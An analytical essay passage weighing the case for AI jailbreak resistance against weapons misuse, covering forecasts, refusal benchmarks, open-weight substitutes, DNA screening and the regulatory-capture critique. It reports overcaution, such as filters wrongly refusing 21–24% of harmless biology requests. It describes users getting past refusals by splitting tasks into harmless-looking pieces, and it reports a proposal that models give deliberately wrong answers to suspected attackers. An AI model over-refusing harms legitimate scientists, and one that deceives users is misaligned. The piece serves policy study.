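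In other cases, users didn't need to bypass any safeguards. The orthopoxvirus application and the two toxin projects went ahead because Anthropic had designed its biology filter to keep novices from making known weapons, and this research fell outside that scope. A Russian buyer of restricted equipment mostly asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Making the model more resistant to jailbreaks would not have stopped any of this work, because Anthropic would have had to refuse more kinds of request or find out more about who was asking. Anthropic drew the same conclusion about advanced biology, and now argues that developers should offer help with it only to users they have checked.

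A third group, between these two, split harmful projects into tasks that each looked harmless. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the user divided up the work. That figure comes from a single user. Like any per-request block rate, it doesn't show how many of the user's goals the refusals prevented.

Refusals sometimes had an effect. They kept the bird flu researcher on weak models, and Zhipu, a Chinese AI company trying to copy the hacking skills of American models, gave up on Fable because of its safeguards. These two cases are the best support in the reports for the premise that jailbreak robustness can deny people help. Both involved strong filters on a narrow subject.

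But Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best one, whose safeguards it thought were weaker. The chikungunya researchers' service sent its refused questions to a competitor, and the attacker in the Talos logs found an uncensored model. The NCSC also found attackers in Britain using cheap open models. So the premise that no unguarded substitute gives the same help looks false for much ordinary hacking. The reports don't show whether it holds for biology, because Anthropic didn't say which model received the chikungunya questions or whether it answered them.

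## Whether the early warnings predicted what came

The main defence of the weapons rationale is that the companies were warning about models that didn't exist yet. If so, the thin evidence of 2023 matters less than whether the predictions came true. Tests of what models know, measurements of how much they help people, and actual harm can each support a prediction, and one may support it even if the others don't.

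### What Amodei told the Senate

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) grouped the risks of AI by how soon they might arise, with bias, privacy and misinformation in the short term and loss of control in the long term. Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the next two to three years, when people might be able to misuse AI for large-scale destruction, particularly with biology.

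He said some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had found that models could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". A straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that in two to three years models would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers put guardrails in place. That could give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

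He was blunter in person. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him as saying that the models would be "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", and the quoted sentence has no caveat about guardrails. But according to The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), he also told the hearing that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon.

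His extrapolation was looser than it sounded. Amodei estimated a model's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He thought the first was growing two- to fivefold a year, the second was doubling every one to two years, and the third was doubling every year. The yearly growth is therefore somewhere between

$$2 \times \sqrt{2} \times 2 \approx 5.7 \quad \text{and} \quad 5 \times 2 \times 2 = 20$$

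That means anything from a 32-fold increase over two years at the slow rate to an 8,000-fold increase over three years at the fast rate. Amodei didn't say how much more power a model would need to fill in the missing pieces, so the dates were a judgement and didn't follow from the trend.

He also gave no probability and no test. A fair reading is that by July 2026, a model without guardrails should have been able to get someone without specialist training through every difficult step, whether or not anyone carried out an attack. *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, a play-money prediction market based on the testimony, has similar terms and a deadline at the end of 2026. It would count an unreleased model but not a general plan without the important details. Traders at one point put the chance at 64%. One commenter doubted that a company would ever announce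 such a result clearly, and expected at most a vague statement about concerning capabilities.

### How the forecast did

Amodei's prediction came true early on tests of knowledge. By April 2025, three months before the period he had forecast, OpenAI's o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test. But no published trial had shown models filling in *all* the missing pieces by July 2026. The biologists who wrote virus protocols with Claude Mythos Preview that spring still averaged 4.3 errors that would have ruined the procedure.

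Some people outside the companies thought models could already help build such weapons. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, concluded that existing models could guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. It argued from examples, which can show that a model gives good guidance but not that a novice could follow it. Amodei was more careful, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), six months before the end of the period his prediction covered, that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. In September Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 *may* have crossed the company's threshold for help with known weapons, a statement about as vague as the commenter had expected.

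The evidence on measured help supports his forecast less well. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took place two years after his testimony and found no significant benefit on its main measure. His proviso about guardrails can't explain that result, because the participants used models with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial doesn't establish whether the models of 2026 would help, and people wrote better plans with AI in several other trials. His forecast of measurable help therefore remains unconfirmed, and it looks doubtful for the first of the two years.

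Nobody has reported a large biological attack carried out with AI. Critics who hold this against Amodei are scoring a prediction he didn't make.

His vaguest remark has held up best. After discussing biology at length, he said he suspected similar misuse might be possible with cyber, chemical and nuclear weapons. Within three years, state hackers were using Claude to break into organisations, but Amazon's trial found no material uplift for chemical or nuclear attack plans.

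Dean Ball, a sceptic, doubted in *AI Biorisk* in early 2024 that chatbots would add much to what the internet already offered. He was wrong about written work, where novices later did far better with models. He also doubted that AI could radically simplify making a weapon, and the one large laboratory trial did not refute this. Ball also predicted that leading models would soon be "old news", which would make rules aimed only at the leading companies ineffective. Open-weight models have since largely caught up on the virology test.

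### Forecasters with no chatbot to sell

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

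Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. SecureBio and the institute found that o3 had done it by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. Some of the experts worked at biosecurity think tanks, which had more reason to exaggerate the pace than to play it down, yet their forecasts were still at least five years too late. This is good evidence that Anthropic was not unusually alarmist about the *knowledge* models would have.

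This doesn't show that the risk of an epidemic is now five times as high. The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They put the risk at 1.5% if AI did well on a test, but at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, which would be far more dangerous. The institute also surveyed a different panel later in 2025, after o3 had passed the test. Parry and colleagues report that this panel's median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's estimate *without* the advance. The two panels may have differed in outlook, but forecasters seem to find a hypothetical test score more alarming than an actual one.

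The first panel also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if governments required leading models to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts judged these measures together, so their answers can't show how much the jailbreak protection would contribute.

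### Cyber forecasts that have come due

Forecasters also underestimated models' hacking skills. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The best score on Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions, had been 35%. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. Most of these people expected very fast AI progress overall, so a more typical group might have missed by more. AISI's November 2025 trend estimate also proved too slow, though AISI had warned that its curves weren't predictions.

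The same survey included questions about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cyber level would rise from low to medium and a 30% chance that the CBRN level would rise from medium to high. Both levels rose. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts, and says GPT-5.2 seems to have met the bar for such help. Epoch AI infers too much from the label, because OpenAI had moved to the high level as a precaution, and in December 2025 it described GPT-5.2 as only "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer.

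The clearest test of actual harm so far is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which covered critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before 1 July 2026. The criteria were fairly broad, since AI-written phishing emails counted as AI involvement, and a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million counted as disruption. Even so, the organisers ruled that no such attack had happened.

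The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* from around February put the chance of a disruptive attack in the six-month period at 15%, down from 20% in mid-January. That estimate is a fairer test than the forecasters' final 4%, which came when the deadline had almost arrived. No qualifying attack happened, which was the likely outcome at 15%, so the forecast did reasonably well. The result counts against anyone who thought such an attack was nearly certain in those six months, though the question left out spying and attacks by ordinary criminals.

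| Forecast | Tests of capability | Measured help to people | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei on biology, 2023 | Largely right | Better plans, no clear benefit in the laboratory | Not forecast |
| Amodei on cyber, 2023 | Right | Attackers worked faster, but without a controlled comparison | Break-ins, no mass casualties |
| *AI Biorisk*, 2024 | Too sceptical | Wrong about written work, right so far about the laboratory | No AI-enabled biological attack reported |
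| Forecasting Research Institute, early 2025 | Too slow by five years or more | Considered only as a scenario | Concerns 2028 |
| Epoch AI, hacking test for 2025 | 20 points too low | Not asked | Not asked |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, to July 2026 | Not asked | Not asked | 15% in February; did not happen |

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel to forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI will report for 2026, a total not yet known. Reported losses had doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. If losses keep growing at their average rate since 2022, they will reach about $27 billion in 2026. Only a total well above that would suggest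 that AI had made things worse, and even then much of the increase might come from fraud rather than hacking.

### Forecasts that are hard to fail

OpenAI's warning included no date, so the company could repeat it for months. Righetti quotes OpenAI as saying in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. The company was still using the phrase that December, when it had a much better model.

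A forecast can include a number and still be hard to check. A US senator's 2005 survey of experts estimated a 50% chance of a CBRN attack within five years, but a single 50% forecast is equally consistent with an attack and with no attack. The ten-point rise in Righetti's model is more useful because a laboratory trial could check it. He also proposes a second test, which is whether a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. If Amodei had named a result like that in 2023, there would be much less room to dispute whether his warning came true.

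A second objection is that Amodei's prediction about capability was easy to get right. Models were improving at almost everything, so anyone who predicted in 2023 that they'd be far better at tax law or organic chemistry by 2026 would also have been right. This objection is mostly correct. A prediction deserves credit to the extent that people who disagree with it would have predicted something else, and many people who doubted the bioweapons warning also expected better test scores. They disagreed with Amodei about whether those scores would turn into practical help.

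Still, people who expect rapid progress can be wrong. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey predicted a score of 88% on a well-known programming test, but the result was 81%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the project's staff forecast the hacking test particularly well but expected too much progress on other benchmarks. But the virology result surprised most of the specialists in the institute's survey, so Amodei deserves some credit for expecting biological knowledge to improve quickly.

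### Why the absence of attacks proves little

Large biological attacks are so rare that a few quiet years are almost no evidence either way. Take Righetti's yearly chances of 0.15% without dangerous AI and 1% with it, and suppose someone thinks the two situations equally likely. After *n* years without such an epidemic, the odds that AI is dangerous are

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.9985}\right)^{n}$$

to one. Three quiet years would lower the probability from 50% to 49.4%. It would take about 128 quiet years to bring it down to 25%.

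Attacks would also lag behind the models that made them possible. In the survey behind Righetti's estimates, about 85% of the expected successes among science graduates came from people who kept trying for at least six months. Someone who started with a model released in spring 2026 might still be trying.

The lack of attacks has several explanations, with different implications for jailbreaks. Safeguards may have stopped people, but they can't be the only explanation. If closed chatbots' refusals were all that held attackers back, some should have switched to open-weight models.

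Another possibility is that hardly anyone wants to use a bioweapon. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, but Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use such a weapon. Still, one database that Righetti used lists 130 attempts by terrorists and similar groups to obtain a biological weapon, 26 of which succeeded.

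The remaining explanation is that models don't help enough, as the laboratory trial tentatively suggests for novices in 2025. The absence of known attacks isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, but investigators could help by publishing what failed plotters had asked a chatbot, whether it refused, and where the plotters got stuck.

### Preparing before the danger arrives

Defenders reasonably reply that safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits for proof will have nothing ready when it comes. Amodei told the senators to "skate to where the puck is going" and set policy for the technology that would exist two or three years later.

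Anthropic's own timing fits the argument. It launched Claude Opus 4 with its new weapons filters in May 2025, 22 months after the testimony and two months before the earliest date in the forecast. A developer that had relied on the median answer in the institute's survey would have aimed for after 2030 and been years late for the virology result. So a developer shouldn't plan around the most likely date. It should start when

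$$P(\text{danger arrives before the safeguard is ready}) \times \text{harm the safeguard would prevent} > \text{cost of starting now}$$

This can justify starting even if the danger will probably come much later, because the early work mostly takes researchers' time. The formula counts only the harm that the safeguard would prevent, so the argument depends on the safeguard working.

"We have to prepare" and "we could not rule it out" can both justify almost anything. To be more than an excuse, the argument for preparing needs a named capability, a rough date, an estimate of how long the safeguard takes to build, and a result that would make the developer drop the safeguard. Anthropic gave a capability and a date in 2023, at least loosely. Of the four, developers have the most reason to avoid specifying the result that would change their minds, since it could show that they were wrong.

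The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed said in advance how a repeat of the laboratory trial in 2026 would change their estimates. They would put the risk of a large outbreak at 1.3% if half the people with models completed the core tasks, and at 0.3% if only 5% did. A developer could easily publish the same kind of commitment for its filters, including which questions it would start answering again after another null result.

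Amodei argued for mandatory testing as well as filters. Laws often take longer to prepare than software, which strengthens the case for starting early. They are also much harder to undo if the forecast turns out wrong, so a law based on a prediction about the next three years should expire unless legislators renew it.

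## Whether jailbreak resistance would reduce the risk even if it is real

Even if chatbots can help people make biological weapons, making them harder to jailbreak may not be the right remedy. An attacker may get past the filters or use another model. Controls on materials such as synthetic DNA may prevent more attacks than any change to a chatbot. Every filter also blocks some scientists who mean no harm.

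### Safeguards that leak

Zhang and colleagues found that novices were far more accurate with models, and also examined whether safeguards had hindered them. They report that 89.6% of the participants who used models gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards", and conclude that the safeguards did little to hinder dangerous use.

That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports. The researchers used software, including language models, to sort participants' written comments, so someone who never mentioned refusals counted as having had no difficulty. They didn't measure how often participants got past a refusal. Participants could also switch between several companies' models, and a developer might be happy for its model to answer many of the questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The study does show that novices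 working on sensitive biology in 2025 rarely met an obstacle they thought worth mentioning.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 52 models refused requests when no jailbreak was attempted. Biologists wrote 398 requests that they thought a chatbot should refuse from the general public, and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Refusal rates for the risky requests ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

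Newer models generally refused more. OpenAI's refusal rate rose from 11–26% in the GPT-4 generation to 47–73% in the GPT-5 generation, and Google's rose from 9–12% to 45–54% between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. But most models answered every question on one topic, which the researchers don't name for safety reasons, and even the strictest Claude models answered most of them. The rates also changed within weeks. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky requests rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

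Defenders reply that a leaky barrier can still delay attackers and expose them. Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, which raises the average number of tries needed for one success from about 1.2 to 23. Each failure is also a chance to catch the user. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the company bans the user after a failed attempt with probability *d*, the chance of getting an answer before a ban is

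$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

If we assume *d* is 10%, the classifiers reduce the chance of getting one answer from 98% to 32%. For someone who needs five separate answers, the chance of getting all of them falls from 92% to 0.3%.

This calculation's weak point is that it assumes attempts are independent. An attacker who finds a working method can reuse it, so getting five answers may be hardly more difficult than getting one. A banned user can also open another account. The delay is therefore much more useful if the company quickly notices and blocks a working method. The people who persist are also likely to be more capable, so a filter that stops 90% of people may remove less than 90% of the danger.

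### What a lead of several months buys

An attacker doesn't have to get past one model's filter if another model will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky requests in *BioTIER*, and using six models instead of one raised the total only to 388. An attacker wouldn't need to strip the refusals from an open model, which outside developers did for $200 in 2023.

However, Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive answer, right or wrong, and DeepSeek-V3.1 is an older model. The relevant substitute is the best model that will answer. When the researchers retested four leading closed models in July, about 60% of the risky requests were answered by at least one of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 added none to that total. So one company's strict filter does little against people willing to try its competitors.

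Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and how much that lead helps depends on whether models are still becoming more dangerous. The hypothetical chatbot would cause 500 expected deaths a year without safeguards, and its filters stop 80% of attackers from getting its help. If an equally helpful open model appears after six months, the filters prevent 200 deaths in those six months and none afterwards.

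Now suppose that the added harm from the newest closed model grows by 500 deaths a year, and that open models stay six months behind. The open model would then always add 250 fewer deaths a year than the closed one. Attackers whom the filters turn away get only the weaker help, so the filters prevent 200 of those 250 deaths every year for as long as the growth and the lag last. Critics who say open models make filters pointless are therefore right only about help that open models already give.

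If closed models have only a short lead over open ones, jailbreak resistance also delays attackers more than it stops them. Someone who starts a year-long project today with a chatbot that refuses to help may have an equally capable open model halfway through.

In biology, closed models may already have lost their lead over open ones in answering questions. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, and they scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with an expert reference score of 31%. Closed models could still be ahead on longer tasks, such as writing a complete protocol. Nobody appears to have published a trial that gives the same planning task to users of a leading closed model and users of an open one, and this is probably the most important missing evidence on whether filters are worth having.

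### How Reflection justified releasing Beam

Reflection justified releasing its own open-weight model, Beam, by pointing to existing substitutes. It rated Beam's biological weapons risk as "Limited", which under its safety framework means that the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or expand the threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. People can already download Kimi K3 and keep it permanently, so withholding Beam would not take away the help they can get from Kimi K3.

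For a single release, this reasoning is sound if the models are comparable. Beam came first on the pathogen questions, but by only 0.3 percentage points. It did much worse than Kimi K3 at redesigning DNA sequences to get past suppliers' checks, scoring 27.9% against 46.2%. But the reasoning can't justify releasing the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold, because no comparable open model would exist yet. It also depends on developers recognizing which release is the first, which they may not be able to do from tests with as few as ten tasks, like the one on DNA sequences.

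Reflection still trained Beam to refuse. In Reflection's own test, Beam refused 64.6% of the risky *BioTIER* requests and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. These figures aren't comparable with those of Marshall and colleagues because the graders differed. On the same requests, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 61.3% in Reflection's test and 47.1% in theirs.

Since anyone can train those refusals away, leaving dangerous material out of the training data would probably last longer. Reflection removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training text, but put off filtering for particular harms until future models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which includes the DNA task, points out that nobody can recall an open model or control who uses it. It suggests keeping the ability to evade DNA checks out of all models, and giving accredited researchers access to some other sensitive abilities.

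### Screening DNA orders and other physical barriers

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy synthetic DNA. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. This works regardless of which chatbot the customer used, so it avoids the substitution problem that filters have. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) recommended mandatory screening as a particularly effective response to AI, around the time developers were starting to cite biology as a reason for refusals.

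The forum post *my best 11,600-word guess*, a long review of bioweapons policy, reports that screening of DNA orders is still voluntary everywhere. In the United States, an executive order of May 2025 paused a screening framework, and nothing has replaced it. If filters are meant to allow time for better defences, the government has not used that time well. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Their support suggests that they don't think filters are enough, but it is only weak evidence of sincerity because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost.

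Checking that a customer is legitimate may cost little. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order, though it also names cost as a major barrier to wider adoption.

Screening is also imperfect. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins supports legal requirements for screening but says they are "not an absolute barrier" to determined people with scientific expertise. Researchers have used AI to design proteins that resemble dangerous ones in shape but have very different sequences, and these can get past current checks. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that laboratory tests have confirmed the function of only some of these designs, so whether the rest work is unknown.

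Some attacks need no synthetic DNA, and the following two cases did not involve a chatbot either. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult bought salmonella from a medical supplier and poisoned 751 people in Oregon. In 2018 an Islamic State sympathiser in Cologne made ricin, a poison, from castor seeds, and the police caught him after a tip about his order of 3,300 seeds.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known estimate of how much safeguards would help, from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert expected that if AI let half of non-experts make influenza, the yearly risk of a large epidemic would be 1.25%. Jailbreak protection, closed models and DNA screening together were expected to cut that to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline.

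That removes about 89% of the added risk, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't divide the effect between the measures. If the measures on models remove a share *a* of the added risk, and DNA screening independently removes a share *b* of what is left, the medians imply

$$(1-a)(1-b) = \frac{0.4-0.3}{1.25-0.3} \approx 0.105$$

Screening and measures on models could contribute equally, each removing 68% of the risk. But if the measures on models removed only 30%, screening would have to remove 85% for the same overall reduction. Capable open models are already available, so an estimate that assumes leading models are closed probably overstates what jailbreak protection could achieve now.

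Righetti's model shows how effective the physical barriers would have to be if they worked alone. He assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%, and that a third of them would still be caught or stopped. To cancel the increase, the authorities and suppliers would have to stop about 94% of them, before counting the additional people who might try. DNA screening seems unlikely to achieve this on its own.

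Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted favoured combining safeguards on models, DNA screening, monitoring, and preparation for outbreaks. Unlike the other measures, better disease surveillance and vaccines would also save lives in natural epidemics, so a government could justify much of the spending on them even if the weapons rationale turned out to be wrong.

### Scientists whom the filters refuse

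In June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was offline because of the US export order, an anonymous biologist complained in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that Fable's filters blocked even the simplest biology questions, including ones about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also argued that, given the available Chinese models, regulation would delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year.

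The biologist also objected that outsiders can't inspect the tests Anthropic uses to justify its filters. The essay describes apparent errors in a public Anthropic biology benchmark, including a question about which human organ some data came from when the genes belong to a mouse. Such errors are a good reason to have someone independent check the unpublished tests, though they don't show that those tests are bad.

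The essay gives no refusal rates, and its sponsor, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI companies. But two months later Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, evidently because it thought most of them were unnecessary, and this supports part of the complaint.

Marshall and colleagues provide the missing measurements for other Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused 23.7% of the harmless requests and Opus 4.7 refused 21.3%, while most of the 52 models refused fewer than 2%. The researchers deliberately included many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, where the wrongful refusals were concentrated, so these aren't error rates for everyday biology. But the benchmark counts a refusal as correct when an unverified user asks about methods that many virologists use for legitimate research. It therefore leaves out some of the refusals that hinder the people the filters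 affect most.

By a rough calculation, wrongful refusals would take too much of honest users' time to ignore. Righetti assumes that, with dangerous AI, about 0.06 per million science graduates with the necessary skills would try to make a virus in a given year. If every graduate asked one borderline question a year and the filter wrongly refused 21% of those questions, it would turn away about 3.5 million honest people for each attacker. If each lost ten minutes, the total would be roughly 320 working years.

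In the invented example, an unguarded chatbot adds 50 expected deaths per attacker. A filter that always denied the help would clearly be worth the loss of 320 working years. If the availability of open models meant that the filter stopped only 4% of attackers, it would prevent two expected deaths for the same loss of working time, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to keep it. With a wrongful refusal rate of 2%, the loss would fall to about 30 working years, and the case for the filter would be much easier to make.

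A refusal hinders a scientist less if, as defenders sometimes say, the scientist can just use another model. But an attacker can use that model too, which makes the refusal less effective against attackers.

Companies can improve the trade-off. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky requests rose by 28 percentage points, its answers to harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. But a suggestion from Zhang and colleagues could make matters worse. They argue that plausible but wrong answers may deter attackers better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. If a filter misclassified a scientist as an attacker, it would put false information into real research, and the scientist might not notice.

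Checking who the user is would help more than judging each question on its own. Marshall and colleagues propose letting verified researchers ask about sensitive methods while keeping a much narrower set of topics closed to nearly everyone. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos already works somewhat like this for security professionals, whose work includes exploit writing and penetration testing, which Fable refuses. But attackers can steal credentials, and some experts are dangerous themselves. The biodefence scientist whom the US government blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed such a check, so companies would still have to monitor what verified users do.

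## The regulatory-advantage critique

Critics charge that leading AI companies warn about weapons to win favourable rules. They argue that warning that AI models could help people build weapons strengthens the case for rules such as licences for developers or limits on open-weight models, and that these rules burden small companies and open-weight developers more than the leaders. Nobody disputes that the companies gave the warnings, but the other claims need checking against the rules the companies supported and opposed.

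### Who makes the charge

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, made an early version of this critique in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the AI debate to Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his comparison, the Baptists were sincere safety advocates, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted government protection from startups and open-source competitors.

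That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and accused them of attempting regulatory capture.

These accusations were mostly about extinction. LeCun extended his to cyberattacks in November 2025, when Anthropic reported the Chinese hacking campaign. He said people were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

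The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for state rules that he said were damaging startups.

Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, made this critique in more detail in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He objected to three policies that Amodei favours: letting the government block models that fail independent tests, mandatory compliance rules, and export controls on chips. He argued that a ten-person startup couldn't afford the tests or the paperwork. Miller set Amodei's motives aside and focused on what the rules would do, so his argument could be right even if Amodei believes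 his own warnings.

The critique also has a left-wing version. In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), Atal Ahmadzai argues that companies describe their models as independent agents that might "go rogue" so that people blame the machine instead of the company. He writes about loss of control rather than weapons.

Several of the accusers had interests of their own. Andreessen, for example, sat on the board of Meta, then a leading open-weight developer. These interests do not refute the charge, and the same is true of Anthropic's profits and its warnings.

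### What the companies asked for

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the critics their best early evidence. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models, and suggested that one possible threshold was the ability to help create new biological agents. He added that the rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source projects. Two months later, at the hearing where he warned about biology, Amodei told senators that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path", as the Washington Examiner notes.

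OpenAI was less supportive of rules that would soon apply to it. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The EU's final AI Act still included duties for the most capable models. In July 2025, the EU finished a voluntary code for meeting those duties, which included assessing CBRN and cyber risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

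California's SB 1047, proposed in 2024, was a better test of this critique. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. If the leading companies had been warning about weapons to get rules like this, they should have welcomed the bill.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047. That is roughly right for July 2024, when Anthropic declined to support the bill as written and asked legislators to remove a new agency and most of the enforcement that could happen before any harm occurred. But after legislators amended the bill, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom, who later vetoed it, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

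In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a weaker California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements. OpenAI and Google also wanted federal rules to override state laws on advanced AI, while Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

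But Anthropic didn't welcome every state bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder, objected that New York's RAISE bill could expose smaller companies to heavy fines. Some safety advocates called this plainly false, because it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training.

OpenAI's change of mind about licences counts against the critique. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Two months later OpenAI applied its strictest biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent. If the company had adopted the weapons rationale to get a licensing system, it had little reason to keep acting on that rationale once it no longer wanted one. Meta fits the critique even less well, because it opposed the rules that cyber, chemical and biological risks might justify, yet its safety framework covered only those risks.

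That leaves Anthropic as the one leading developer that has fairly consistently both warned of weapons and asked for binding rules.

### Whom the rules would bind

A fixed compliance cost hurts small companies most. Suppose audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on them, and one with revenue of $20 million would spend half. If the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, none of them would spend more than 2%. So whether the law would put smaller rivals at a disadvantage depends largely on where legislators set the threshold.

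| Law or bill | Training compute | Who has the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10²⁵ operations | Any developer of such a model |
| SB 1047 (2024, never became law) | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Any developer of such a model |
| SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developers with revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |

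The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its middle tier covers developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Smaller developers of models the bill covers would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. One sponsor says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill is aimed at a "handful of companies", not startups.

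Legislators have therefore mostly done what critics said they wouldn't. One reason Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Sacks's more recent complaint has more force. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill of its own, and the 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that it puts the line at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act. Sacks said this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A rough calculation shows why he might worry. A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a model at the threshold would take

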